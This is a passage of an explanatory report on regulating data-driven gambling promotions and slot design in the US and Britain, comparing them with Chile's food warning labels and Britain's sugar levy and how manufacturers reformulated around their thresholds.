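As of early October 2026, no court had ruled on the allegations or certified the proposed class. The class would cover customers nationwide whom the model flagged or who received promotions because of it. The plaintiff wants DraftKings to return the money customers paid after it targeted them, pay damages and end the practice.

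Regulators have acted faster than the court. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and survey how every licensed sportsbook uses AI, according to Tupikova's *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (2026). Maine is also monitoring the matter, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026). In October, Louisiana's gaming board put off renewing DraftKings' five-year licence and gave it a four-month permit while investigators look into the reports, according to Pearson's *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (2026).

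### Proving what an offer cost

Courts may want to know how much a customer lost because of a promotion, rather than how much the customer lost in total. In April 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania partly dismissed another proposed class action over DraftKings' promotions. Mealey's *Partial Dismissal Granted In Class Suit Over DraftKings ‘Deceptive’ Advertising* (2026) reports that some claims failed because the plaintiffs had not shown an "ascertainable loss" and the losses they asserted were "inherently speculative".

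Customer B shows why this is difficult. With the bonus, B bets $90 and loses $9 on average. B would have lost $4 anyway, so the bonus caused $5 of the loss. Subtracting the $3 that B received leaves $2 of damage. A single week's results would not show this, because one lucky or unlucky bet would outweigh such small averages.

Separating the two requires the uplift, which a company estimates by comparing customers who did and did not get an offer. If the *Vest* case reaches the stage at which each side must hand over documents, DraftKings' experiments may be the best available evidence of what its promotions cost people on average. They would be less useful for any one plaintiff, since an uplift model predicts the behaviour of people like him and cannot show what he himself would have done.

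### Baltimore's lawsuit

A city can avoid part of this problem by asking for penalties instead of compensation. Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025 under its Consumer Protection Ordinance, which bans unfair, abusive or deceptive trade practices. The city is seeking civil penalties and a court order to stop the conduct. People in Maryland bet more than $457 million with the two companies in January 2025, compared with $51 million with their closest competitor.

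The city describes a sequence that starts with "bonus bets" for new customers. In March 2025 DraftKings offered them six $25 bonus bets, $150 in total, to use within seven days. Bonus bets usually pay out the winnings but not the stake, so they cost the company much less than their face value. If a $25 bonus bet has a 48% chance of winning $25, it is worth $12 on average, and all six are worth $72. New customers thus see an offer of $150 and have a reason to bet six times in their first week.

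Baltimore also alleges that the companies use data to identify people who seem to have gambling disorders and exploit them, through VIP programmes with personalized rewards and algorithms that help choose the notification most likely to prompt the next bet. The city cites reporting that one online gambling company owned by Flutter, FanDuel's parent, kept at least 186 attributes on each customer, including how inclined they were to gamble and how readily they responded to marketing. It contrasts this with other markets, such as Britain, where it says a FanDuel affiliate uses customer data to protect people.

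This complaint is weaker evidence about AI than the Times investigation that came more than a year later. The city relies heavily on press reports, and the 186 attributes belong to a sister company, not to either defendant. A long list of attributes shows what a company could predict, but not how it used the predictions. The allegation that companies deliberately target people with disorders also goes further than the account of the former DraftKings employees, who said the company targeted customers for their responsiveness and declined to check for harm. Baltimore might not need to prove deliberate targeting of people with disorders if a court decides that ignoring obvious harm is itself unfair.

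Front Office Sports reported that FanDuel would not comment on the lawsuit. So far the parties have argued about which court should hear it. The companies moved the case to federal court, but in November 2025 a federal judge sent it back to state court, where "all agree the city has an advantage", according to *Baltimore’s lawsuit against DraftKings sent back to state court* (The Daily Record, 2025). In March 2026 the companies urged a federal appeals court to reverse that decision (Briseño, 2026, *DraftKings, FanDuel Seek Federal Court For Baltimore Suit*).

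### Consent from a problem gambler

An English case relied on data protection law instead. In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, decided in January 2025, a recovering gambling addict, whom the court anonymized as RTM, sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming, another Flutter brand. He argued that they had unlawfully collected his data through cookies, used it to profile him and sent him personalized marketing while his gambling was out of control.

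Companies in Britain generally need a person's consent for advertising cookies, and the gambling company also relied on consent to send RTM marketing. The law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. RTM had gone through the steps of agreeing, but the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, found that his consent did not meet this standard because his compulsion to gamble had undermined his ability to choose freely about marketing that encouraged it. Without valid consent, the company had no lawful basis for sending him the marketing, and the profiling behind it was also unlawful.

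The claimant did not have to prove that Sky had set out to exploit him, or even that it knew he was a problem gambler. This makes the ruling much more favourable to claimants than the American cases, in which plaintiffs have to show a broken promise or an unfair practice. But the judge decided one man's case on its facts, and did not hold that personalized betting promotions are unlawful in general. It is also a first-instance ruling, so its authority depends on any decision by the Court of Appeal.

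This reasoning is hard for a company to apply, because everyone ticks the same consent box. To find out whose consent might be invalid, the company would have to analyse people's gambling for signs of lost control, which means more profiling. It could instead stop sending personalized offers to anyone whose play shows warning signs, and accept losing some profitable customers who have no gambling problem.

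In September 2024 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reprimanded Sky for passing people's data to advertising companies through cookies before they had a chance to refuse. It also investigated whether Sky was deliberately misusing data to target vulnerable gamblers, and found no evidence that it was. If a system can cause harm simply by looking for responsive customers, an investigation into deliberate targeting may find nothing even when vulnerable people get the marketing.

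### What happens when the messages stop

None of these cases shows how much direct marketing changes people's gambling. People who receive a lot of betting messages bet more, but companies also send more messages to people who bet more, so the correlation is weak evidence that the messages increase betting. A randomized trial can separate the effect of messages on betting from the effect of betting on messages.

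A team including researchers from Central Queensland University ran an experiment with 227 Australians who bet on sports or races. They randomly assigned some participants to opt out of betting companies' direct messages and others to keep receiving them, then followed both groups for two weeks. Those who opted out placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% less short-term harm from gambling. Since spending differed by more than the number of bets, the messages seem to have increased both how often people bet and how much they spent per bet.

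This is the best available evidence that direct marketing causes people to gamble more, and the effect on harm suggests that some of the extra gambling was harmful. The sizes of the effects are less certain. Gambling spending is very uneven, so in groups of about a hundred people a few heavy bettors can shift the average a lot. Participants also knew which group they were in, and switching off messages in their betting accounts may have made some of them think about how much they gamble and cut down partly for that reason. Two weeks is too short to tell whether people would have returned to their old habits or found the offers again by opening the app.

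The trial also compared messages with no messages, however they were chosen, so it cannot show how much machine learning adds. To measure that, a company would need to spend the same budget on two random groups of customers, with the model choosing bonuses for one group and the other receiving bonuses picked at random, then compare losses and signs of harm. DraftKings ran experiments on customers to test its model, and its records might already contain something close to this comparison for losses. But if such an experiment didn't measure harm, damage to customers would appear in the results only as revenue.

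Opting out helps only people who do it, and people whose gambling is out of control may be the least likely to opt out. Even people who ask for help limiting their betting can still get promotions. A ProPublica reporter deliberately bet like a problem gambler and turned on tools designed to slow customers down. According to Pearson, the DraftKings app's design and promotions kept encouraging more betting, and the company gave the reporter VIP status. This is a single account, and it doesn't show which model, if any, was involved. Regulators in Ohio have since proposed limiting when companies can send advertisements to customers who use such tools.

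## Rules on gambling design in Britain and the United States

Britain mostly regulates the gambling product itself. It limits how fast an online slot machine can run, which results can trigger celebratory effects and how much a player can stake. Play became less intense after the first rules took effect, though people did not gamble less overall. American lawmakers and regulators have focused on customer data. They want to stop betting companies from using AI to track people or tailor offers to them, but most of their measures are still proposals.

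### What the British rules change

The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling companies in Great Britain, introduced design rules for online slots in October 2021. In January 2025 it extended most of them to other online casino games. The current versions are in its *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)*.

The first group of rules limits speed. At least 2.5 seconds must pass between the start of one slot spin and the next. For other casino games the minimum is 5 seconds, except in poker between players. Companies also cannot offer "turbo" or "quick spin" features that bring the result forward. Every spin is another chance for a win to reinforce betting, so a slower game reinforces it less often per hour. It also limits how fast people can lose money. If a round takes $t$ seconds, the player stakes $s$ and the company keeps a share $h$ of all stakes, then

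$$\text{expected loss per hour} = \frac{3600}{t} \times s \times h$$

At 2.5 seconds per spin, a player can make at most 1,440 spins an hour. If the company keeps 5% of the money staked (an invented figure), a player betting £1 per spin would lose up to £72 an hour on average. At one spin per second, the average loss would be up to £180 an hour.

Another rule bans companies from using winning sounds or visuals for false wins, where the return is at or below the stake. Without the rule, a slot might return 40p on a £1 spin and play the same music as for a real win, although the player has lost 60p. Sounds that regularly accompany wins can become rewarding themselves. Suppose a game returns more than the stake on 10% of spins and less than the stake on another 20%. The chance of going ten spins without a winning sound is 3% if the game plays one for both kinds of return, and 35% if it plays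 one only for real wins. The rule therefore makes the apparent rewards rarer without changing any payout. The law firm Wiggin explains that the Commission was concerned about players getting a misleading impression of whether they were ahead.

The ban on autoplay, which lets a game keep spinning after a single press, doesn't obviously weaken reinforcement. It might even strengthen it, because every win now follows an action by the player. But the game now stops after each spin unless the player chooses to continue. The Commission cited research linking autoplay to players losing track of their gambling and finding it difficult to stop, according to About Manchester. The proposal had little support from any group that responded to the consultation, and some questioned the evidence, according to the law firm Harris Hagan.

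The government limited stakes on online slots to £5 per spin from 9 April 2025, and to £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from 21 May, Wiggin reports. It had considered limits from £2 to £15, according to *Government response to consultation* from DCMS, the department responsible for gambling. The limits reduce the size of each win and loss but don't change how often wins occur. At the maximum speed, and with the same 5% share, they cap expected losses at £144 an hour for younger adults and £360 for older ones, who could still lose £1,000 in an evening.

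### A broader duty not to exploit problem gambling

Most of these rules belong to a standard called RTS 14, which is meant to make companies design products responsibly and "minimise the likelihood that they exploit or encourage problem gambling behaviour". One requirement, which covers all forms of gambling, is that products must not actively encourage customers to chase their losses, raise their stakes or continue after they have indicated that they want to stop. For example, a company cannot offer a free game to someone who has chosen to leave.

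A feature breaks this requirement if it "could reasonably be expected" to make such behaviour more likely, so the Commission does not need to prove that a company meant to exploit anyone. The company is responsible whether a person or a model chose the feature. For example, it would be responsible if an optimization system learned to offer free games to people who were leaving.

*AI*, an article by another law firm, CMS, applies RTS 14 to AI that personalizes games and marketing, and advises companies to adopt protections and keep evidence of them. The standard fits personalized games better than marketing, because a bonus emailed the next morning to someone who has never said they want to stop may be just as harmful but is harder to describe as a product feature.

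### Play after the 2021 changes

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compares the six months before the slot rules with the six months after, using data from a sample of large gambling companies.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slot sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins over six months | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
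| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

These figures imply that the average session fell from about 182 spins to 155, but the number of sessions rose by 20%, so total spins rose by almost 3%. The number of sessions lasting over an hour rose by about 6%, though they made up a smaller share of all sessions. The Commission concludes that play became less intense, which is reasonable for the average session. It does not follow that people gambled less on slots, and the companies' revenue from slots continued to grow.

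The comparison has no control group, and other changes could have affected the results. Many companies had adopted similar design changes before the deadline, which would make the rules look less effective than they were. Some had also set their own maximum stakes, which could explain part of the fall in large bets. Covid restrictions were also changing during this period.

The Commission also surveyed about 300 slot players in each of three rounds. The share who said they spent more on slots than they could afford fell from 33% in September 2021 to 25% in March 2022. The share reporting a recent binge was 33% in both months. Enjoyment did not fall, which weakens the objection that slower games would be less fun for players without gambling problems. The samples were too small for a thorough analysis of people with gambling problems, who had the most to gain from the rules.

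### Players who go elsewhere

A stricter rule can backfire if people move to games or companies that it does not cover. The Commission found no sizeable increase in revenue from other gambling products after the 2021 changes. The share of slot players who reported playing in several tabs, browsers or accounts at once fell from 31% to 22%. Few people complained about losing autoplay. Some of them pointed out that "auto clicker" tools could replace it, and others reasonably objected that repeated pressing caused physical discomfort.

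The Commission also found no evidence that players had moved to unlicensed sites, but it acknowledges that the size of that market is inherently difficult to measure. This finding is weak reassurance, because a licensed company can't see what its former customers do on unlicensed sites.

Even a small shift to unlicensed sites could matter, because those sites have little reason to follow the rules. Suppose everyone starts with the same losses, a rule cuts losses by 5% for people who stay on licensed sites, and people who leave lose twice as much as before. Total losses would rise if more than about one person in 20 left.

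The stake limits seem more likely than the speed rules to drive people away from licensed sites. Someone who dislikes a 2.5-second wait can still play the game there, but someone who wants to bet £50 a spin no longer can. The limits affect few spins, since only 0.1% were above £10 after the 2021 changes. But people who bet that much can lose a lot quickly, so where they go matters despite the small share of spins. The 2023 assessment came before the stake limits, so it has no evidence of their effect.

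### American proposals aimed at AI

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Congress' *SAFE Bet Act* (2025), which Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in March 2025. It would make accepting sports bets illegal under federal law, except in states whose rules meet federal standards, one of which restricts AI. *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a tracker on GamblingHarm.org, describes similar bills that several states have considered.

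| Measure | Conduct it would prohibit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE Bet Act (federal) | Using AI to track an individual's bets, create an offer targeting a specific individual, or create a gambling product such as a microbet | In committee as of December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 2398 | Using AI to track an individual's bets, create offers targeting a bettor or group of bettors, or develop betting products | Stalled in 2025 |
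| Illinois HB 1565 | Collecting data with the intent to predict how someone will gamble in a particular situation | Stalled in 2025 |
| Oklahoma HB 1537 | Using AI for tracking, tailored offers or generating bets | Stalled in 2025 |
| New York A8916 | Using AI for tracking and advertising | Pending in late 2025 |
| New York S5537 and A4279A | Sending push notifications and text messages from betting apps | Pending in late 2025 |

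A microbet is a bet on an event within a match, such as the next play. As of December 2025, the Senate had taken no action on the SAFE Bet Act since referring it to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced (U.S. Congress, 2025).

The federal bill's ban on tracking could block useful systems because it has no exception for protecting customers. A company might be unable to use a model to spot someone whose bets grow after every loss. Its ban on individual offers may be too narrow. A company could sort customers into groups by predicted response, send everyone in a group the same bonus, and then argue that it had not targeted a specific individual. The Illinois bill closes that gap by including groups. The federal bill also does not define "artificial intelligence", so companies could dispute whether a simple statistical formula counts.

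Other parts of the SAFE Bet Act would limit targeted offers without mentioning AI. They would ban VIP programmes, bonuses that encourage deposits when a customer's balance is near zero, and rewards worth more than $5 that depend on how much or how often someone gambles. An uplift model is less valuable to a company that can offer few bonuses. The bill would also ban bets placed after a match has started, which would remove most microbets however a company created them.

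Rules that single out AI also face a political risk. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order intended to block state AI laws, and critics expected to challenge it in court. A ban on notifications or VIP bonuses is less likely to be affected by that dispute because it applies regardless of the technology a company uses.

### New York's proposed rules

New York's gambling regulator has gone further than the state legislature. In October 2026 it formally proposed two rules (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). One would bar companies from using AI to customize bonuses or bets. That rule would apply to every gambling licensee in the state, not only sportsbooks (Tupikova, 2026, *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*). Gaming Intelligence reports that an earlier draft also covered suggested bet amounts.

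That draft avoided the main problem with the SAFE Bet Act's tracking ban by still letting companies use AI to look for signs of problem gambling. Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets* lists 11 triggers in the draft that would require a company to intervene. They include depositing more than $10,000 in 24 hours, cancelling a withdrawal three times in ten days, and ending two betting sessions in a week with less than $1 in the account. The company would first send the customer information. If the signs continued, it would require the customer to watch a video, then suspend the account until the customer had spoken to its responsible gambling lead.

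The money thresholds are so high that Customer B in the earlier bonus example, who bets $90 a week, would never reach them. The behavioural triggers could still apply to B, since a customer with any budget can run an account down to nothing. The formal proposal's thresholds effectively copy guidelines from New Jersey, which DraftKings says it already follows. One leading advocate dismissed the New York rules as "the appearance of reform". The regulator's chair, Brian O'Dwyer, warned that if the industry did not solve the problem itself, it might not like the regulator's solution.

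### The rule Massachusetts already had

Massachusetts has restricted the use of bettors' data since 1 September 2023, according to Hunton's *Massachusetts Sports Wagering and Data Privacy Regulations Take Effect*. Under the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Sports Wagering Data Privacy* regulation, a sportsbook cannot use a customer's data to promote bets or offers based on:

- a period in which the customer did not use the app;
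- the customer's actual or predicted income, debts, occupation or medical conditions;
- the customer's use of betting limits, cooling-off periods or other protective tools;
- an algorithm or AI system that the company or its supplier knows or reasonably expects to make the platform "more addictive".

The first item would cover an automatic email to anyone who had not bet for three days, whether or not AI was involved. The second would stop a company from predicting who has a gambling disorder and targeting them, if the disorder counts as a medical condition. The list does not mention a customer's predicted response to a bonus, so the commission would probably have to rely on the final item to stop an uplift model, but the regulation does not define "addictive".

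The commission deliberately limited that item to what companies know or reasonably expect. Vixio's *Massachusetts Signs Off On Sports-Betting Data Privacy Regulations* reports that Makarious, who worked on the wording, said it would be unfair to hold companies responsible for unknown effects. He added that "reasonably expected" should stop them from "burying their heads in the sand". The wording could matter in a case like DraftKings, where former employees say the company shelved attempts to predict gambling problems. Even if a company that declines to measure harm does not know that its marketing is addictive, a regulator could argue that it should have expected this.

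The industry objected to the regulation before it took effect. In Vixio's *Massachusetts Approves Sports-Betting Data Privacy Regulation*, a critic warned that it would stop companies from working as they do in every other state and reduce tax revenue. He said customers would gain little because they could already opt out. A loss of revenue is plausible, since targeted offers make money, but the opt-out argument is weaker because the people most at risk may not opt out.

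When the commission ordered its review of sportsbooks' AI in September 2026, Commissioner Paul Brodeur called the New York Times report on DraftKings disturbing but said that similar technology is common in other consumer businesses (方, 2026, *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估*). The commission had already set up an AI working group and, in November 2025, asked the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, to study AI in betting, including its uses in marketing and player protection. The commission's chair, Jordan Maynard, told the Guardian in 2025 that technology used to target bettors could also promote healthy behaviour.

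### What regulators can check

A regulator can check the British speed rule with a stopwatch. Independent test houses examine new games before release, and the minimum spin time is the same for every customer. By the time of its assessment, the Commission had found no new games that breached the 2021 rules.

But these rules leave a company free to optimize everything else, including the payout pattern, the artwork, the bonus rounds and the order of games on the screen. If a slower game earns less per hour, the company can search for a version that people open more often. The rise in sessions after 2021 is consistent with such a search but does not prove that companies did this.

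Rules on data can cover personalized offers, but it is hard to tell whether companies obey them. Two customers might receive identical $25 bonuses, one because a model predicted that the customer would respond and the other because every new customer got the bonus that week. To tell these cases apart, an inspector would need the company's code or its records of how it selected people. Massachusetts requires reports every six months on trends in customers' behaviour and on efforts to reduce addiction, but the regulation does not require the reports to include how companies choose offers. Three years after its rule took effect, the state's commission still had to ask sportsbooks how they were using AI.

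A limit on messages would be easier to enforce than the AI bans. Under New York's S5537, an inspector could open an account, place a few bets and see whether the app sent notifications. The evidence for the bill is also better than the evidence for the AI bans, because the Australian trial tested stopping the messages, not removing AI from them. However, a general ban would also stop offers to people who enjoy them and gamble without difficulty. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting customers opt in, as long as companies could not keep asking them to.

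## Warning labels and sugar taxes

Two well-studied food laws set rules that an inspector can check by reading a packet. In 2016 Chile began requiring black warning labels on packaged food that exceeds limits for sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. In 2018 Britain began taxing soft drinks according to their sugar content. Afterwards Chileans bought less sugar, and British soft drinks contained less of it. Companies also changed many recipes to bring products just under the thresholds for a warning or tax, often by replacing sugar with sweeteners.

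### Chile's black octagons

Chile's law covers packaged products with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat. If such a product exceeds a limit, it must carry a black octagon with the words "high in" and the name of the nutrient, or "calories". Companies cannot market labelled products to children under 14, and schools cannot sell them. The government tightened the limits twice. These are the limits for solid food, per 100 g:

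| | From June 2016 | From June 2018 | From June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 350 kcal | 300 kcal | 275 kcal |
| Sugar | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 5 g | 4 g |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |

The sugar limit for drinks was 6 g per 100 ml at first and 5 g from 2018. That year the government also banned television advertising of labelled products between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.

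*Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2024) tracked the purchases of 2,844 urban households from 2013 to 2019 and compared them with a projection of the trend before the law. In the year after the 2018 changes, households bought 36.8% less sugar than projected from products above the final limits. They made up for part of this with other products, so total sugar purchases fell by 20.2% and total calories by 8.3%, or 36 kcal per person per day. Nearly all the reduction in sugar came from drinks.

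The law applied to the whole country at once, so the researchers had no unaffected households for comparison, and their results depend on the projection. Taillie and colleagues acknowledge that some results changed when they used a shorter period before the law. They estimate that the first phase reduced calories by 40 kcal a day, whereas in an earlier evaluation the estimate was about 16.

Shoppers and manufacturers both contributed to the fall in sugar from drinks. Sehgal, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change*, calculate that it fell from 17.1 g per person per day before the law to 13.2 g in the first phase and 11.2 g in the second. In the first phase, new recipes for existing drinks accounted for 1.1 g of the fall and lower drink purchases for 1.2 g. In the second phase, new recipes accounted for only 0.3 g, while switching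 to other drinks accounted for 1.1 g. The switching in the second phase is some evidence against people ceasing to notice warnings, but these are simple before-and-after differences, so some of the fall might have happened without the law.

Food recipes also changed. In *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025) found that the share of best-selling products exceeding at least one of the final limits fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% in early 2020. Among sweet spreads, the share above the sugar limit fell from 58% to 14%. Sweets and sweet baked goods hardly changed.

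### Children's weight

The first evidence that the law affected health came in June 2026. *The impact of Chile’s multipronged food labelling and advertising law* (Paraje, Valdés and colleagues, 2026) analysed school height and weight records for 321,597 children aged 4 to 6. Children who started pre-kindergarten in 2012 or 2013 finished first grade before the law began. Those who started in 2014 spent about six months of first grade under the law, and those who started in 2015 up to 18 months of kindergarten and first grade. The researchers compared how the share of overweight children changed from grade to grade in each group.

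After 18 months under the law, girls were 2.9% less likely to be overweight or obese than the pattern in earlier groups would predict, and boys were 2.4% less likely. About half the children were already overweight, so the reduction is a little over one percentage point. The effect is small, but the study covers only the first and loosest set of limits.

The design cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed for those school years. For girls, the groups' weights showed signs of diverging before the law, and Paraje and colleagues advise caution about those results. They could not check the 18-month group for earlier divergence because it had only one measurement from before the law. For boys, six months under the law had almost the same effect as 18 months (2.2% against 2.4%), although a longer period would be expected to have a larger effect.

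The study also cannot show which part of the law worked, because the labels, marketing limits and school bans took effect at the same time. A country that copied only the labels might get a smaller benefit.

### Britain's soft drinks levy

Britain announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and introduced it in April 2018, which gave manufacturers two years to change their recipes. They paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, 18p per litre on drinks with 5 to 8 g, and 24p per litre on drinks with more. Pure fruit juice, drinks made mostly of milk and drinks from small producers were exempt.

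Manufacturers reformulated on a large scale, mostly before they owed any tax. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* reports that 71% of the sugar-sweetened fizzy drinks in its 2014 sample contained at least 8 g of sugar per 100 ml. By 2018 only 18% did, and 63% contained less than 5 g.

*The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* (Luick, Bandy and colleagues, 2024) tracked the drinks on Tesco's website every week from November 2017 to March 2020. Of 87 drinks that started in the levy's top tier, 39 dropped below 5 g of sugar per 100 ml and another 13 moved to the middle tier. Irn Bru, a Scottish soft drink, went from 10.3 g to 4.7 g. Only 3 of 175 exempt drinks that started above 8 g fell below it. This comparison makes it much more likely that the levy caused the change, and Chile's researchers had no similar comparison. The Tesco data count products on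 the website, so they don't measure how much of each people bought.

The evidence on health is less direct. Luick and colleagues cite studies that associated the levy with lower obesity among girls in their last year of primary school and with fewer children going to hospital to have decayed teeth removed. The benefit to teeth is plausible because sugar causes decay. The levy's effect on obesity is harder to isolate because obesity has more causes, and *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* describes a public health campaign and a government drive to cut sugar in food that ran at the same time. Earlier research found no evidence that people bought a smaller volume of soft drinks, so any benefit probably came from the drinks containing less sugar.

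### How an optimizer answers a threshold

A company that wants to avoid a warning label can ask its software for the best-liked recipe that meets the limit:

$$\max_x\ L(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s \le 10$$

where $L(x)$ is the predicted liking score of recipe $x$ and $s$ is its sugar in grams per 100 g. Take a chocolate pudding with 12 g of sugar and 4 g of fat. An invented model of its appeal, where $f$ is fat in grams per 100 g, is

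$$L = -48.4 + 15.2s + 13.6f - 0.5s^2 - 0.5f^2 - 0.8sf$$

The last term makes fat more valuable when there is less sugar.

| Recipe | Sugar | Fat | Liking | Sugar warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 g | 4 g | 70.0 | Yes |
| Sugar cut, nothing else changed | 10 g | 4 g | 68.0 | No |
| Best recipe within the limit | 10 g | 5.6 g | 69.3 | No |

The optimizer recovers almost two-thirds of the lost appeal by adding fat. The new pudding has no sugar warning but about 6 kcal more per 100 g, since fat has more than twice as many calories per gram as sugar. Chile's warnings cover saturated fat and calories but not total fat, so a company could use vegetable oil and avoid those warnings too. A sweetener or a thicker texture might recover even more of the appeal without the added calories.

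In this model, cutting sugar to the limit lowers liking by 0.18 points times the square of the grams removed, so removing 2 g lowers it by 0.7 points. If a biscuit with 32 g of sugar had the same curve, getting down to 10 g would lower its score by 87 points, more than the pudding's entire score. Its maker would do better to keep the sugar and accept the label. This fits Rebolledo and colleagues' finding that companies mostly changed products that were already near the limits.

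Chile's breakfast cereals show the pattern most clearly. The figures are from Rebolledo and colleagues, per 100 g of cereal:

| | Before the law | Early 2017 | Early 2019 | Early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar limit in force | None | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Median sugar | 22.0 g | 19.0 g | 14.0 g | 9.5 g |
| Sugar exceeded by the sweetest quarter | 30.0 g | 22.0 g | 24.0 g | 29.9 g |
| Median sodium | 183 mg | 190 mg | 215 mg | 275 mg |

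The median sugar content stayed below each new limit and ended just under it. The sweetest cereals dropped just below the first limit, then returned to their old sugar level once the limit had fallen far below them. Manufacturers have little reason to keep a cereal at 22 g if it will carry a sugar warning anyway. The samples contained different products each year, so this pattern might partly reflect which cereals were on sale. Sodium rose as sugar fell, perhaps because manufacturers used salt to make up for lost flavour, but it remained well under its own limit.

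Britain's levy creates similar incentives. A drink with 10.3 g of sugar saves 6p per litre in tax by dropping just below 8 g and 24p by dropping just below 5 g, but nothing more by going lower. This may be why three times as many top-tier drinks went below 5 g as stopped in the middle tier. Sehgal and colleagues suggest more continuous thresholds or graduated incentives, which would keep rewarding companies for further cuts. The disadvantage is that a drink just above 5 g would no longer save 18p per litre with one small sugar cut.

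### Sweeteners in place of sugar

Manufacturers often used sweeteners to get below Chile's sugar limit. Zancheta Ricardo, Corvalán and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in the Use of Non-nutritive Sweeteners*, compared 999 products before the law and about seven months after it began. Of the products that dropped below the sugar limit, 34.4% had started using a sweetener, versus 2.8% of the others. The share that relied on sweeteners may be higher, because manufacturers could have added more to products that already contained one.

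The drinks that Chileans bought stayed about as sweet. Rebolledo, Bercholz and colleagues (2022), in *Did the sweetness of beverages change*, converted each non-sugar sweetener into the amount of sugar that would taste equally sweet. Compared with the earlier trend, sweetness from sugar fell by the equivalent of 2.5 g of sugar per person per day, while sweetness from other sweeteners rose by 2.7 g.

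People took in less sugar, which is better for their teeth and probably for their weight. But if the aim is to make products less compelling, replacing sugar with sweeteners may have achieved little, because the drinks are just as sweet. Children who grow up with them may also keep a strong taste for sweetness. *Maternal consumption and perinatal exposure to non-nutritive sweeteners* reports that in a later survey of 1,489 products in Santiago, more than half contained a sweetener, as did over 98% of juice powders and flavoured milks aimed at children. Parents who wanted to avoid sweeteners in those products had almost no choice. *Influence of the cautionary legend on non-nutritive sweetener (NNS)* reports that Mexico and Argentina learned from Chile and required a notice on products containing sweeteners.

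Mondelez and NotCo report faster development with AI, so it probably makes this kind of reformulation cheaper. However, the Chilean and British studies do not record what tools companies used. Faster searches for new recipes would let companies adjust more products each time a limit changed, and balance several limits at once. The saving may not matter much for drinks, because Chilean manufacturers switched to sweeteners within months using methods that were already routine. It could matter more for foods such as biscuits, where companies have to replace sugar's bulk and browning as well as its taste.

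Before setting a sugar limit, a regulator could use the same software to find the best-liked recipes that would comply and see what replaces the sugar in them. If the replacement looks harmful, the regulator could add a second limit.

### What carries over from tobacco

Researchers who compare ultra-processed food with cigarettes want governments to borrow from tobacco control. In slides from The Milbank Quarterly, they propose taxes on high-risk products, limits on marketing to children, warning labels and restrictions on what shops near schools can stock. They also propose subsidies for minimally processed food. Tobacco policy needed no equivalent, because people who quit smoking don't have to replace cigarettes the way they would have to replace ultra-processed food.

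Marketing limits transfer most easily because they do not require anyone to settle whether food is addictive. Children are poor judges of advertising either way. The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, and Chile's daytime ban on television advertising for regulated food is similar. Chilean children saw 73% fewer television advertisements for these foods after the restrictions, according to Global Food Research Program's *Chile curbing children’s weight gain with food labels and marketing limits*. How much this affected their diets is unknown.

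Taxes work well when people can easily switch to something similar. A shopper can replace a sugary cola with a diet one, and the manufacturer can change the recipe. The fat in cheese is harder to replace. A broad tax on ultra-processed food would also cover much of what many families eat, so it would burden them more than a tax on cola would.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker for warnings. Every cigarette is harmful, so every packet can carry the same warning, and companies can't remove it by changing the recipe. Food warnings need a cut-off, so companies can avoid them by reformulating products to fall just below it. The warnings still inform shoppers about products above the cut-off, and Sehgal's results suggest that shoppers respond to them.

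A product standard would go further by banning the sale of foods that exceed a limit, such as one on sugar. It would cover the sweets and biscuits whose makers accepted Chile's warning labels rather than cut sugar. But people know biscuits are sweet when they choose them, and a ban would take that choice away from those who eat a few a week without harm. A sugar standard might also regulate the wrong property, because soft texture and energy density may cause much of the overeating in feeding trials. Regulators could in principle set a standard for eating speed, measured by timing volunteers, but the results would vary more than laboratory measurements of sugar because people eat at different speeds.

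### Legal definitions of ultra-processed food

Laws can also define food by how companies make it. In October 2025 California adopted a law that defines ultra-processed food and will phase the products of most concern out of public schools by 2035. To meet the definition, a product must contain certain industrial additives, such as emulsifiers, colours or flavour enhancers. It must also either be high in saturated fat, sodium or added sugar, or contain a sweetener or another listed substance. State health officials then decide which of these products are "of concern".

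An additive test that includes sweeteners closes the main loophole in Chile's sugar limit, because a drink that replaces sugar with sucralose can still count as ultra-processed. But a company could remove the listed additives and keep the sugar and fat. A biscuit made of flour, butter and sugar would pass the test even if it were easy to overeat.

Critics object that definitions based on processing group together foods with very different effects, and even supporters of the cigarette comparison accept this. People in the British feeding trial lost some weight on ultra-processed food that followed nutrition guidelines. California's nutrient test partly answers the objection by narrowing the category. A rough definition may be good enough for a school, which can serve something else, but a tax or warning on every product in the country needs more precision.

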